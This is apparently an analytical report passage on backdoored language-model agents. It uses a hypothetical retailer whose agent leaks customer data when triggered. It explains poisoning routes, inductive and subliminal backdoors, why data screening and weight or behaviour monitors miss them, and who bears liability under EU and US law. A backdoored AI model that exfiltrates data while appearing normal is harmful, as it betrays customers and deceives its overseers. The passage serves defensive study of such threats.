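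Comparing traces with each other would help in this case. The retailer could list every address that receives data in its traces and check the unfamiliar ones. A server that received customer details in 200 traces but appeared nowhere in the company's systems would stand out. This check takes little work and would probably have exposed the poisoned shop data, but it works only if the harmful action appears in the data.

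*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley et al., December 2025) introduced inductive backdoors, which a model learns from harmless training examples. The examples need not include the trigger or the bad behaviour, because the model infers both from a pattern across them. Someone who reads the examples one at a time finds nothing to remove, and searching for the trigger also fails.

With subliminal learning, an effect Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025, even the pattern may be invisible to a reader. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Researchers tell a teacher model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of numbers. They keep only the answers that consist entirely of correctly formatted numbers and fine-tune a student model on them. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes says cats,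 although its fine-tuning data contained only numbers.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, note that standard auditing of the data wouldn't catch this. They suggest examining gradients, which show how each example would change the model's weights. In their experiments, the gradients of such data correlated with the change the researchers had made inside the teacher to give it the trait. This is promising, but the retailer wouldn't know what change to look for.

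Researchers disagree about how much this threatens real developers. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they updated all of a model's weights instead of training a LoRA adapter, and that it was weak when the adapter was very small or very large. The effect also depended on the prompt. In one test, they fine-tuned a student model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. Before fine-tuning, the student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. Afterwards, it did so in 97.9% with the system message used in fine-tuning, but in only 0.9% with a different one.

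They conclude that subliminal learning is too fragile to pass on behaviour reliably. That is reassuring for a retailer that fine-tunes all the weights, but less so for one that trains an adapter, because that retailer would probably use the same system message in training and deployment. The effect is also most consistent when teacher and student come from the same original model, but *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites recent work which found that the effect can pass between different models if the teacher's data covers a broad range of topics.

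Nief and colleagues tested preferences for animals, trees and bands. Making an agent call a particular tool with the attacker's address is a much more specific behavior. For now, subliminal learning is a stronger reason not to rely on data screening than it is to think such attacks on agents are practical.

### Guardrails on a running agent

Guardrail models can also check each observation and action while the agent works. Boisvert and colleagues tested Granite Guardian and LlamaFirewall this way, ending the task whenever either flagged something. In the shop, the student trained on environment-poisoned traces still leaked data in every triggered task. On the web tasks, its attack success rate was 91.7% without a guardrail, 84.6% with LlamaFirewall and 92.7% with Granite Guardian.

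The most encouraging result came from LlamaFirewall, which reduced attack success from 54.6% to 36.8% on a 3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on half-poisoned retail data and tested on airline tasks. In the shop and airline tests, it wrongly flagged at most 3.3% of tasks, but it usually did little to reduce attack success.

### How Watch the Weights works

A guardrail model reads an agent's inputs and outputs. The method in *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) instead monitors what happens inside the model. It assumes that fine-tuning leaves a pattern in the weights and that a backdoor's trigger strongly activates this pattern.

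**Weight difference.** The method subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's weights:

$$\Delta W=W_{\text{post}}-W_{\text{base}}$$

It does this for two matrices in each layer, chosen because their outputs directly affect the model's activations. The retailer needs a $W_{\text{base}}$ from before anyone planted the backdoor. If the upstream model was already poisoned, subtracting its weights would remove most of the evidence.

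**Main directions.** A standard technique called singular value decomposition splits $\Delta W$ into separate directions, ordered by how much each contributes to the change:

$$\Delta W=\sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^{T}$$

Each $u_i$ is a direction in which fine-tuning changed the layer's output, and $\sigma_i$ measures the size of the change. The method keeps the 20 directions with the largest $\sigma_i$ from each matrix, or 40 per layer, so a 32-layer model has 1,280 directions to monitor.

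To calibrate the method, the developer runs the model on ordinary inputs. For every token, the method measures how closely the model's activations line up with each direction and records the highest and lowest values as the limits of the normal range.

While the agent runs, the method flags any input that falls outside the normal range in any direction, then widens the range to include it. A second use of the same trigger might not raise an alarm, so the retailer should take the first one seriously.

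Zhong and Raghunathan's method needs neither the trigger nor the poisoned data. They tested it on nine combinations of trigger and training method, all with backdoors that made a chatbot comply with harmful requests. It flagged between 93% and 100% of triggered conversations in eight of them and 66.67% in the ninth, a lower rate that they attribute to the trigger words being common in the calibration data. The false positive rate was below 1% in all nine.

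### Why it flagged nearly everything in the agent tests

Boisvert and colleagues tried Watch the Weights on the backdoored agents they had fine-tuned on clean data. It flagged every attack, but also 97% of clean tasks on τ-Bench and 100% on WebArena, so it barely distinguished between the two.

They attribute the false alarms to the calibration data. For τ-Bench, they used 1,000 samples from the clean fine-tuning data, most of which were general examples of tool use. The normal range reflected those examples, so ordinary airline tasks looked abnormal. For WebArena, they used 10,000 traces that another project had collected on the same websites, but this still didn't work.

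Zhong and Raghunathan prove a limit on false positives that helps to separate a poor match from a shortage of data. Suppose a new clean input comes from the same source as the $n-1$ calibration inputs. It has at most a 1 in $n$ chance of setting a new maximum in any one direction, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With $t$ directions, the false positive rate is at most about:

$$\text{FPR}\lesssim\frac{2t}{n}$$

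With 1,280 directions and 10,000 calibration inputs, the limit on the false-alarm rate is about 26%. If Boisvert and colleagues kept the default settings, too little data can't explain the 100% rate on WebArena, so the calibration traces must have differed from the test tasks in a way that affected the model. With 1,000 inputs, the limit is above 100%, so any false-alarm rate is possible and too little data may have contributed to the false alarms on τ-Bench.

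The original tests avoided this problem by calibrating on a broad mixture of real and synthetic chat. The resulting range also gave false positive rates of at most 0.39% on a set of exam questions, so calibration data doesn't always have to match the task exactly. But mixtures this broad are harder to find for agents, because their inputs depend on the tools and websites they use.

The retailer could calibrate on its own customer-service records, which should match better than any public dataset. It would need about 256,000 records to bring the limit down to 1%, although the real rate might fall that low with far fewer. It would also have to make sure none contained the trigger, because a triggered record would widen the normal range and could hide later attacks.

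Other researchers have looked for internal signs that different backdoors share, so that developers wouldn't need to calibrate a detector for each model. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise prompts that triggered one backdoor, then applied it unchanged to others. Its ROC-AUC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across six models, where guessing would score 0.5. This suggests that different backdoors share some internal features, but a detector this weak would miss many attacks or raise many false alarms. The study tested only backdoors that affected what the models wrote, not how they used tools.

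### Can a detector learn from an agent's behaviour?

If the retailer rents its model, it can't examine the weights or activations, but it can record what the agent does. *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (Sanna, 2025) tested whether a classifier could recognise a backdoor from such records, and whether the classifier would still work if the retailer changed models.

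Sanna collected 1,198 traces from agents built on six models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. Half of the traces contained a simulated backdoor and the rest were benign. Sanna converted each trace into 51 measurements, such as the time between steps, the number of files read and the amount of data going in and out. For each model, Sanna trained a classifier on about 160 traces, then tested it on about 40 other traces from each of the six models.

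A classifier trained on one model's traces averaged 92.7% accuracy on that model's traces and 49.2% on traces from the other models. Half of the traces were benign, so 49.2% is no better than guessing. Much of the drop came from timing, because the models worked at very different speeds.

A classifier trained on traces from all six models reached 89.8% accuracy. Adding the name of the model that produced each trace raised this to 90.6%, a difference of about two traces in a test set of roughly 240. Sanna presents the version with model names as a solution, but the improvement came almost entirely from including every model in the training data.

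These results suggest that a company with a behavioural detector should retrain it when switching models. They are much weaker evidence that the detector would catch a learned backdoor, because none of the agents had one. Sanna simulated the backdoors by putting a few malicious examples in the agent's instructions or replacing its tools with compromised versions, and the paper explicitly excludes backdoors in the weights.

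The simulated attacks were also easy to notice. With malicious examples in its instructions, an agent read an average of 12.3 files instead of 2.1, whereas the retailer's agent makes only one extra tool call. Sanna also checked that every backdoored trace differed measurably from normal ones in at least two ways, which excluded the attacks hardest to detect. Sanna acknowledges that the timing measurements may partly reflect the providers' hardware and network delays.

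### What is visible at each stage

| Stage | What the retailer can examine | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | Its own traces, including any trigger and harmful action in them | The data behind the upstream model |
| Before deployment | The finished model's weights, including changes from either source | The trigger, unless a scanner recovers it |
| While the agent runs | The real trigger and the action that follows | Backdoors that nobody has triggered yet |

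Checking at one stage doesn't replace checking at another. Even a perfect filter on the retailer's traces wouldn't catch a backdoor already in the upstream model. Li and colleagues tested several defences against attacks from other stages of fine-tuning and found that they rarely worked. A company that can run several checks should therefore spread them across the stages instead of running similar ones on the same data.

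### Flagging an action and stopping it in time

A monitor on a running agent prevents harm only if it raises the alarm before the harmful action takes effect. Sanna's classifier takes less than a millisecond, but some of its measurements, such as the total duration of a task, are available only after the task has finished. By then, the customer's data has already leaked. The alarm could still protect other customers if the retailer acts quickly. If an attacker triggers 20 leaks an hour and staff take three hours to respond, 60 customers will have their data leaked.

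Watch the Weights can flag triggered prompts earlier, before the model generates any output. In eight of Zhong and Raghunathan's nine setups, it flagged at least 93% of them at that point. In the ninth, it flagged 27.27% at that point and 66.67% once the answer was complete. Even the later flags could come in time for an agent if its software holds each tool call until the check has finished.

Zhong and Raghunathan also describe removing the flagged direction from the model's activations and letting the model continue the task. They tried this on models that developers had trained to forget certain topics, and the effect varied a lot between models.

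False alarms do more harm when software stops actions automatically. Sanna gives an example with 10,000 agent sessions a day, 100 of them backdoored. The detector would miss about 7 of the backdoored ones and wrongly flag about 703 normal ones. Reviewing the flagged sessions afterwards would be a lot of work for staff, but ending them immediately would cut off about 703 customers every day.

The same false positive rate would matter far less in data screening. The retailer would lose about 280 of 4,000 clean traces, which it could replace or do without. It can therefore use a much stricter filter on its training data than on its live agent.

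## Who bears the loss when a backdoor goes unnoticed?

Suppose the retailer's agent leaks the details of 10,000 customers before anyone notices. This time, the retailer paid an outside developer to fine-tune the model. The developer downloaded the upstream model from a hub and bought traces from a data vendor. The attacker caused the loss, but nobody is likely to find them, so it falls on the customers, these companies and perhaps the retailer's insurer.

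The customers bear the loss first. A bank may refund fraudulent charges on a customer's card, but nobody can make her address private again. Most customers won't know which company leaked their data, so they won't know whom to ask for compensation.

If the retailer discovers the leak, it has to investigate, warn its customers, replace the agent and deal with claims. Suppose this costs $60 per customer, or $600,000 in total. The retailer will then try to recover the money from its suppliers and its insurer. How much it gets back depends largely on the contracts it accepted before deploying the agent.

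### Who can look and who pays

| Party | What it can inspect | What it can prevent | What it stands to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | The agent's replies | Very little, beyond sharing less data | Money, time and privacy |
| Deployer (the retailer) | Tool calls and outgoing traffic, and the weights if it runs its own copy | Leaks to unapproved servers, and unnecessary access to data | Compensation, fines, repair costs and customers |
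| Developer who fine-tuned the model | The traces, and the weights before and after fine-tuning | Use of a suspicious model or dataset | Damages up to the limit in its contract, and the client |
| Data vendor | Its contractors' work and the tools its teacher agents used | Poisoning by contractors or through those tools | Often no more than the price of the traces, and future sales |
| Upstream model's maker | Its training data, training process and weights | Poisoning and tampering before release | Its reputation, but often little money if the model was free |
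| Model hub | Every uploaded file and the uploader's account history | The spread of malware, altered templates and known bad models | Its reputation, and damages up to the limit in its terms |
| Insurer | What the retailer discloses | Careless practices, through its prices and conditions | Any claims the policy covers, possibly many at once |

The companies that could inspect the data often pay little if they miss a backdoor in it. A company has a financial reason to run a check only if:

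$$c<\Delta p\times L$$

Here $c$ is the cost of the check, $\Delta p$ is how much it lowers the chance of a leak, and $L$ is what the leak would cost that company. Suppose the vendor could spend $5,000 to check its traces and lower the chance of this leak by one percentage point. That would save the retailer $6,000 on average, so the check is worth running. But if the vendor can lose at most the $40,000 it charged for the traces, the check saves the vendor only $400 on average.

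The retailer could offer to pay for the check, perhaps through the developer. But the retailer can't easily tell a careful check from a careless one, because the vendor usually reports that it found nothing in either case.

However, the mismatch is only partial. The retailer bears the largest loss and can't see the upstream model's training data, but it controls the agent's tools. It could have stopped this leak by blocking messages to unfamiliar servers, even without knowing that the model had a backdoor. A well-known model maker could also lose far more from damage to its reputation than it would ever owe under a contract, but only if someone traced the leak to its model.

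### Licences, contracts and insurance

Many open-weight models use the Apache 2.0 licence, which was written for ordinary open-source code. The Apache Software Foundation's *Apache 2.0 License* provides the work "AS IS", without warranties of any kind. The licence text in DiffusionData's *Apache License 2.0 Notice* makes the user "solely responsible for determining the appropriateness of using or redistributing the Work". The licence also excludes liability in contract and in tort, which covers wrongs such as negligence. If a model under this licence contains a backdoor, the retailer will usually have no claim against its maker.

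The disclaimer in such a licence applies "unless required by applicable law or agreed to in writing", so it doesn't override laws that companies can't contract out of. The retailer could also pay a supplier for a written promise about the model. The retailer's customers never accepted the licence, so it doesn't remove any rights they have against the model's maker.

A hub's terms can shift more of the loss to the retailer. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Terms of Service*, an automated summary, reports that Hugging Face excludes indirect losses, including lost revenue, profits and data, and limits its liability to what the user paid in the previous 12 months. If the developer paid $20 a month, the limit would be $240, and if it used a free account, presumably zero. A large customer may be able to negotiate better terms, since Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* allow a separate order form or master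 services agreement to be part of the contract.

Companies that rent out models commonly limit their liability in a similar way. A retailer that spent $30,000 on a rented model in the past year could recover at most $30,000 of its $600,000 loss. This limit keeps the price low, because the provider doesn't have to charge every customer for the chance of a huge claim. But it also gives the provider less reason to spend money on preventing rare failures that mostly hurt its customers.

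The retailer has more room to negotiate with the developer and the data vendor. It could ask for records of who produced each trace, permission to audit the vendor, and an indemnity (a promise to cover certain losses). But an indemnity is worth only what the company giving it can pay. A vendor with $50,000 and no insurance could pay only a small part of a $600,000 loss.

Insurance could fill some of this gap, but insurers have started to exclude AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. These policies mainly cover injury, property damage and some claims over published material, so the retailer would probably claim first on a separate cyber policy.

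Whether a cyber insurer pays may depend on how the policy defines an attack. If it covers only "unauthorised access", the insurer could argue that nobody broke in, because the agent sent the data using access the retailer had given it. The retailer would answer that it never authorised the leak. With a broad AI exclusion, the insurer wouldn't need that argument, because it could refuse to pay whether a backdoor, a prompt injection or an ordinary mistake caused the leak.

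Insurers have good reason to be cautious, because a backdoor in one popular model could cause losses at hundreds of companies on the same day. An insurer therefore can't rely on premiums from unaffected customers to cover the claims. It could still insure the retailer up to a fixed amount and require the retailer to restrict the agent's tools. That would probably reduce losses more than a blanket exclusion, which leaves the retailer with the same risk and less money to deal with it.

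### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is the main European law on AI. Its *Article 15*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires high-risk AI systems to include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to tampering with training data (data poisoning) or pre-trained components ("model poisoning").

The retailer's agent probably isn't high-risk. That category includes certain systems for recruitment, credit scoring and other sensitive decisions, and some products with safety functions, but not ordinary customer service. If the retailer used the same agent to decide which customers get store credit, Article 15 could apply.

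Even for high-risk systems, these rules aren't in force yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities, however, have to comply by August 2030.

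The duty also applies to the whole system, so a company can't meet it just by choosing a good model. *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, a report on the draft law by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, stresses that a model isn't an AI system on its own. This seems sensible for backdoors, because restricting an agent's tools can prevent harm even when a scan of the model's weights misses the backdoor.

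**Suppliers.** Article 25 of the EU AI Act divides responsibility between the companies in the supply chain. Most duties fall on the "provider" of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, another company becomes the provider if it puts its name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes an ordinary system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. A retailer that turned a customer-service agent into a credit assessor could therefore take on duties that its supplier never had.

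The original provider would then have to supply documentation, access for testing, and information about "known limitations and failure modes". It can avoid this duty by stating clearly that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Limiting disclosure to what is known also weakens the duty for backdoors, because a provider that never looked for one has nothing to disclose.

The provider of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with anyone who supplies a model, tool or other component for it, setting out the information, technical access and help that the supplier will give. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, explains that the agreement is meant to let the provider meet its own legal obligations. A retailer with a high-risk agent could use this agreement to demand records of where the training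 data came from.

Suppliers of free and open-source components don't need such an agreement unless they supply a general-purpose model. The European Commission's *Recital 89* says developers of other free components should merely be encouraged to document them. A volunteer who publishes a small tool would therefore have no duty to answer the retailer's questions. The Digital Omnibus added fines for breaching Article 25's rules on cooperation and written agreements, but the fines go to the state and don't compensate the retailer or its customers.

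The EU has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, and they already apply. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the makers of these models must tell companies that build on them about the model's limitations, where its training data came from and how they selected it. Makers of open-source models may be exempt from this, but they must still publish a summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't cover the most capable models, which the rules class as having "systemic risk". Their makers must also carry out adversarial testing and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines since 2 August 2026, but makers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

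Someone who fine-tunes a model takes on these duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives the lowest threshold as a third of $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations. A common estimate for training is six operations per parameter for every token. If the retailer's developer trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 40 million tokens, it would use:

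$$6\times(7\times10^{9})\times(4\times10^{7})\approx1.7\times10^{18}$$

That is about 1/20,000 of the threshold. The maker of ProjectDiscovery's backdoored model would also have been far below it. Even for developers above the threshold, the duties normally cover only the modification. The Commission's guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

A computing threshold is a reasonable way to spare small developers paperwork, but it is a poor guide to backdoor risk because planting a backdoor takes very little computing power. Criminals would ignore the paperwork anyway, but the threshold also exempts careless people who merge or compress models and pass on backdoors they never looked for.

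### The revised Product Liability Directive

The AI Act does little to help the retailer's customers get compensation. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, was written for that purpose. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 rules still cover earlier ones. Under the directive, an injured person has to prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that its maker was careless.

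The directive treats software as a product. Its introduction, which the legal database Lexaris reproduces, confirms that providers of AI systems count as manufacturers.

Yet the directive would probably do little for the 10,000 customers. It covers death, personal injury, damaged property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use for work, but it doesn't cover data leaks. A customer might have a claim if the leak caused a medically recognised psychological injury, but most would have to rely on the GDPR, Europe's data protection law. The GDPR lets people claim compensation from a company that mishandles their data, unless the company proves it was in no way responsible. The retailer can't use the directive to recover its own losses either, because only individuals can claim under it.

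The directive matters more if a triggered agent destroys something. Suppose the retailer also stores customers' family photos and its agent deletes them. The customers could claim against the developer that built the agent, and probably against the retailer too if it offered the agent under its own name. They could also claim against the maker of the upstream model if the backdoor was already in that model. A customer could recover the whole loss from any liable company, which could then try to recover some of it from the others. None of them would owe less because a criminal planted the backdoor.

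A company also can't use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person under the directive. An "as is" licence might settle whether the retailer or the model's maker pays, but it wouldn't bind the customer who lost her photos.

The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a backdoored adapter as a hobby would therefore owe nothing under it. A company that builds the adapter into a commercial agent is liable for the resulting damage and can't use the directive to recover the cost from the volunteer.

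Releasing a model for free isn't always enough to qualify. The directive's definition of commercial supply includes supply "free of charge", and IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101 chart* (2024) notes that supplying software in exchange for personal data can count as commercial. It is less clear whether a company qualifies if it gives away a model's weights to attract customers to its paid services. Courts will probably have to decide how closely the free release must be connected to those services to count as commercial.

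A small software supplier can also avoid paying if the manufacturer that uses its software agrees not to seek repayment for damage from defects. The injured customer can still claim from either company, but the manufacturer may have to absorb a loss that its supplier caused. A retailer or developer that accepts such a term should probably check the component more carefully.

A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control counts as its manufacturer. It can escape liability by proving that the defect is in a part it didn't change. This would be hard after full fine-tuning, which changes nearly all of a model's weights. A developer that added only a LoRA adapter would have a better argument, because the original weights are unchanged and anyone can test them separately.

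A manufacturer can also avoid liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Countries can keep or introduce exceptions to this defence. The manufacturer of a backdoored agent might argue that no scanner could reliably find an extra tool call. The customer might answer that the poisoned traces contained that call, so inspecting the data would have revealed it. The defence depends on what was discoverable, whatever checks the manufacturer ran, so it should become harder to use as detection improves.

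The right to claim under the directive also normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, even if a dormant backdoor is first triggered later. Within that period, an injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The ten-year limit is extended to 25 years for personal injuries that take a long time to show.

### Negligence and contract in the United States

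The United States has no federal equivalent of this directive, and the law varies from state to state. To win a negligence claim, a customer generally has to show that the retailer owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused her harm. Some judges weigh what was reasonable with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947):

$$B<P\times L$$

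If the burden of a precaution ($B$) is less than the probability of the harm ($P$) multiplied by its size ($L$), failing to take the precaution is negligent. A company would make a similar comparison for itself, but here $L$ includes harm to other people. Negligence law can therefore correct some of the mismatch in the table, at least where the injured person can sue and prove her case.

Causation would be hard for the customer to prove, because she has to show a more than 50% chance that reasonable care would have prevented the leak. The guardrail models that Boisvert and colleagues tested each caught less than 8% of the directly poisoned samples, so if the retailer's only mistake was failing to run one of them on its traces, the leak would probably have happened anyway. She would have a much stronger case if she argued that the retailer should have blocked messages to unknown servers.

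Today's detectors are weak, which partly protects companies that don't use them from lawsuits. If a scanner caught most leaking agents, it would be easier to sue a company that skipped the scan.

Customers may also struggle to show they were harmed. Federal courts require a concrete injury and have disagreed about whether the risk of future fraud after a data leak is enough.

The retailer's claims against its suppliers depend mainly on its contracts with them. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which states have adopted for sales of goods, a seller can exclude implied promises about quality by selling something "as is". Courts have often, but not always, applied these rules to software. They generally enforce liability limits between businesses, with exceptions for some serious misconduct. Many states also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, so the retailer usually can't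 get around unfavorable contract terms by suing the vendor for negligence.

### The Air Canada chatbot

A small Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Civil Resolution Tribunal, 2024), suggests how a deployer might fare if it blames its AI system. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after their grandmother died. The chatbot said Moffatt could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. Air Canada didn't allow applications after travel, and it refused to pay.

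Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot's answers were accurate. It also rejected the argument that Moffatt should have checked another page. Moffatt received $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

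The retailer would probably do no better than Air Canada by arguing that its agent acted on its own. But Business Law Today, a US legal magazine, points out that the tribunal's decision wasn't a court ruling and doesn't bind courts elsewhere. The case was also about a false statement from a chatbot, while the retailer's agent leaked data because of a hidden attack. The retailer could argue that it took reasonable care and still couldn't have found the backdoor. Air Canada didn't explain what kind of chatbot it used, so the tribunal never had to consider how hard the error would have been to prevent.

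Moffatt also had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, but the retailer's customer has no such evidence because the agent's reply to her looked normal.

### Why the cause is hard to prove

To recover the loss from a supplier, the retailer has to show that its agent sent the data, that a backdoor made it do so, and that this supplier let the backdoor in. The retailer may be able to prove the first point from its logs, if it kept them, but the other two are harder to prove.

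A leak can have many causes, such as a misunderstood request or a prompt injection. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that unwanted changes in a model's output can come from attacks or ordinary faults, and that either can affect the model, its input or its training data. A wrong action may therefore look the same in the logs whatever its cause.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a document from a web search could also corrupt an agent's memory and change its behaviour weeks later in an unrelated session. Chu argues that there may be no detectable anomaly when the memory is corrupted or when the behaviour changes. An investigator who examined only the model's weights would miss the attack, because it is in the agent's stored notes.

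If the retailer can find the trigger in its logs, it can test where the backdoor came from by giving the upstream model and the fine-tuned one the same trigger and tools. If both leak data, the backdoor probably came from the upstream model. If only the fine-tuned model does, the traces are the more likely source, and the retailer can search them for the trigger. The test could wrongly implicate the traces if the upstream model contains the backdoor but can't use the retailer's tools without fine-tuning. It also requires that someone kept a copy of the model and data from each stage.

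Without that evidence, every supplier has a reason to blame another. Suppose the retailer proves that the upstream maker, the vendor or the developer let in a backdoor, but each is equally likely to have done so. Each then has a one-in-three chance of being responsible, so the retailer can't show that any one of them is more likely than not to have caused the loss, and it could bear the whole loss itself.

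Finding the bad traces might not prove that anyone attacked the retailer. A contractor might have left a test address in the data by accident, or a teacher agent might have made the same mistake many times. As with DeepSeek-R1's uneven code, the pattern alone may not show intent. That uncertainty matters if the vendor promised to pay only for losses from malicious code, or if the retailer's insurance covers attacks but not errors. It matters much less under the Product Liability Directive, where a customer has to prove a defect but not how it got there.

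The directive also lets a court order the company to disclose relevant evidence once a customer has shown that her claim is plausible. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the damage, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the customer shows that it is likely. The company can still try to disprove the presumption. These rules would help the customer whose photos the agent deleted, but not one who claims only for leaked data.

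The Canadian tribunal reasoned similarly. Air Canada gave no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, so the tribunal accepted Moffatt's figure and assumed that any missing evidence wouldn't have helped the airline. Courts could do the same when a company withholds its logs or training records. This works less well when the records never existed, so a legal duty to keep them would probably help customers more than another presumption.

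### Where should liability fall?

There is a strong case for making deployers pay first. Customers know which company they dealt with, and that company chose the agent, its tools and the data it could reach. The deployer can also reduce the damage from backdoors that no scanner detects by limiting what the agent can do. But it would be paying for a fault in weights it can't interpret, trained on data it never saw, and a small deployer might go bankrupt and leave its customers with nothing. These problems are better reasons to let deployers recover money from their suppliers and to require insurance for riskier agents than to leave customers to work out which supplier was at fault.

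Upstream developers can see evidence that nobody else can. If a developer finds poisoned data before release, it protects every company that later uses the model, whereas thousands of deployers might each run a worse check and still miss the problem. But a few hundred documents among billions can be enough to create a simple backdoor, so even a careful developer might miss them. The developer also can't control what strangers do to copies of its weights, and it might stop releasing them if its liability were unlimited. It would be fairer to hold it responsible for the exact version it published, which anyone can identify by its hash, and for failing to take reasonable care with the training data, but not for changes other people make.

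Holding hubs liable is attractive because one scan could protect everyone who downloads a model. Hubs already do some scanning. eSafety's *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, explains that the site has partnered with the security company Protect AI to scan models for malicious code, and that users can see the results before downloading. Those scans are much better suited to detecting malware than to detecting learned backdoors.

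Holding a model hub liable for missed backdoors is difficult because of the number of files it hosts. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* reports more than three million models and a million datasets. Scanning them all for backdoors would probably raise thousands of false alarms, and a hub that had to pay for every backdoor it missed might remove all the flagged models or accept uploads only from large companies. Either policy would hurt volunteers most, although many of their models would be harmless.

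Narrower duties would avoid much of this. A hub could be liable if, after receiving good evidence of a backdoor, it kept offering the model or failed to warn people who had already downloaded it. The hub may be the only party that knows who those people are. Neither duty would require it to find every backdoor itself.

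## How much priority should detection get over other defences?

The retailer has a limited security budget, and time its engineers spend scanning a model is time they can't spend restricting what the agent can do. People who think backdoor detection should come first can argue from five premises:

1. Planting a backdoor is cheap.
2. Later training doesn't reliably remove it.
3. The model performs normally without the trigger, so ordinary tests don't reveal the backdoor.
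4. An agent can act on the backdoor, and nobody can undo some of those actions.
5. Many deployers build on the same upstream model, so one backdoor can harm all of them.

The first premise is the weakest because it combines the cost of making a backdoored model with the cost of getting it into a particular company's agent. ProjectDiscovery showed that making one can cost less than $50. Getting it into the agent may not be cheap, and nobody has measured how hard that is.

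Official bodies seem to disagree about how practical poisoning attacks are. In its taxonomy of attacks, NIST (2025) calls them "difficult to mount in the real world" because the attacker needs some control over training. Its real examples are Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the malware-checking service VirusTotal, all of which kept learning from data that strangers sent them. Two months later, the US National Security Agency published *AI Data Security* (2025) with CISA, the FBI and agencies from three other countries. It described poisoning web datasets as a viable threat even from attackers with few resources, and put the cost at roughly $60 to $1,000.

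The disagreement is smaller than it looks. NIST's remark comes from a chapter on predictive systems such as classifiers, and NIST accepts in its chapter on generative models that poisoning may be practical. An attacker may also be able to poison some dataset cheaply but still find it hard to reach a chosen victim.

An attacker who poisons data also can't be sure that the backdoor will work. Li and colleagues found that attacks which edit a model's weights had less effect on modern open-weight models than on earlier ones. Another attack, which carries a backdoor from one language to another, had reportedly worked almost perfectly on larger models, but it failed entirely on the models Li and colleagues tested, which had 1 to 4 billion parameters. An attacker who publishes a whole model can be more certain, because they can test the backdoor first.

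If all five premises are true, they show that backdoors are dangerous, but not that detection should come first. A retailer could accept the danger and still prefer to restrict the agent's tools. The argument needs a sixth premise, that money spent on detection prevents more harm than the same money spent on other defences.

### Objections to putting detection first

**Most known attacks use methods other than backdoors.** OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, lists ten main risks for AI agents. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) gives a real example for most of them. In EchoLeak, hidden instructions made an AI assistant leak data. Other examples involve a poisoned memory and an attack through a tool that connects agents to GitHub. None of the named examples is a learned backdoor. Prompt injection is already a serious problem.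 Attackers who get ten attempts succeed about half the time, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*.

A supporter of detection could reply that incident counts overrepresent attacks that people can recognise. A prompt injection leaves its text behind, while a leak from a backdoor can look like an ordinary mistake. Experts also don't rank risks by counts alone. Prompt injection tops OWASP's separate list for language model applications despite relatively few recorded cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026).

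That reply is reasonable, but the same list doesn't put backdoors near the top. OWASP (2026) says its research drew on thousands of real incidents, and Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* reports that practitioners also voted. Supply chain risks fell from third to fourth, and data and model poisoning from fourth to fifth. Excessive agency, which means giving a system more power to act than it needs, rose from sixth to third. The list ranks risks rather than defences, but its order gives some support to working on permissions first.

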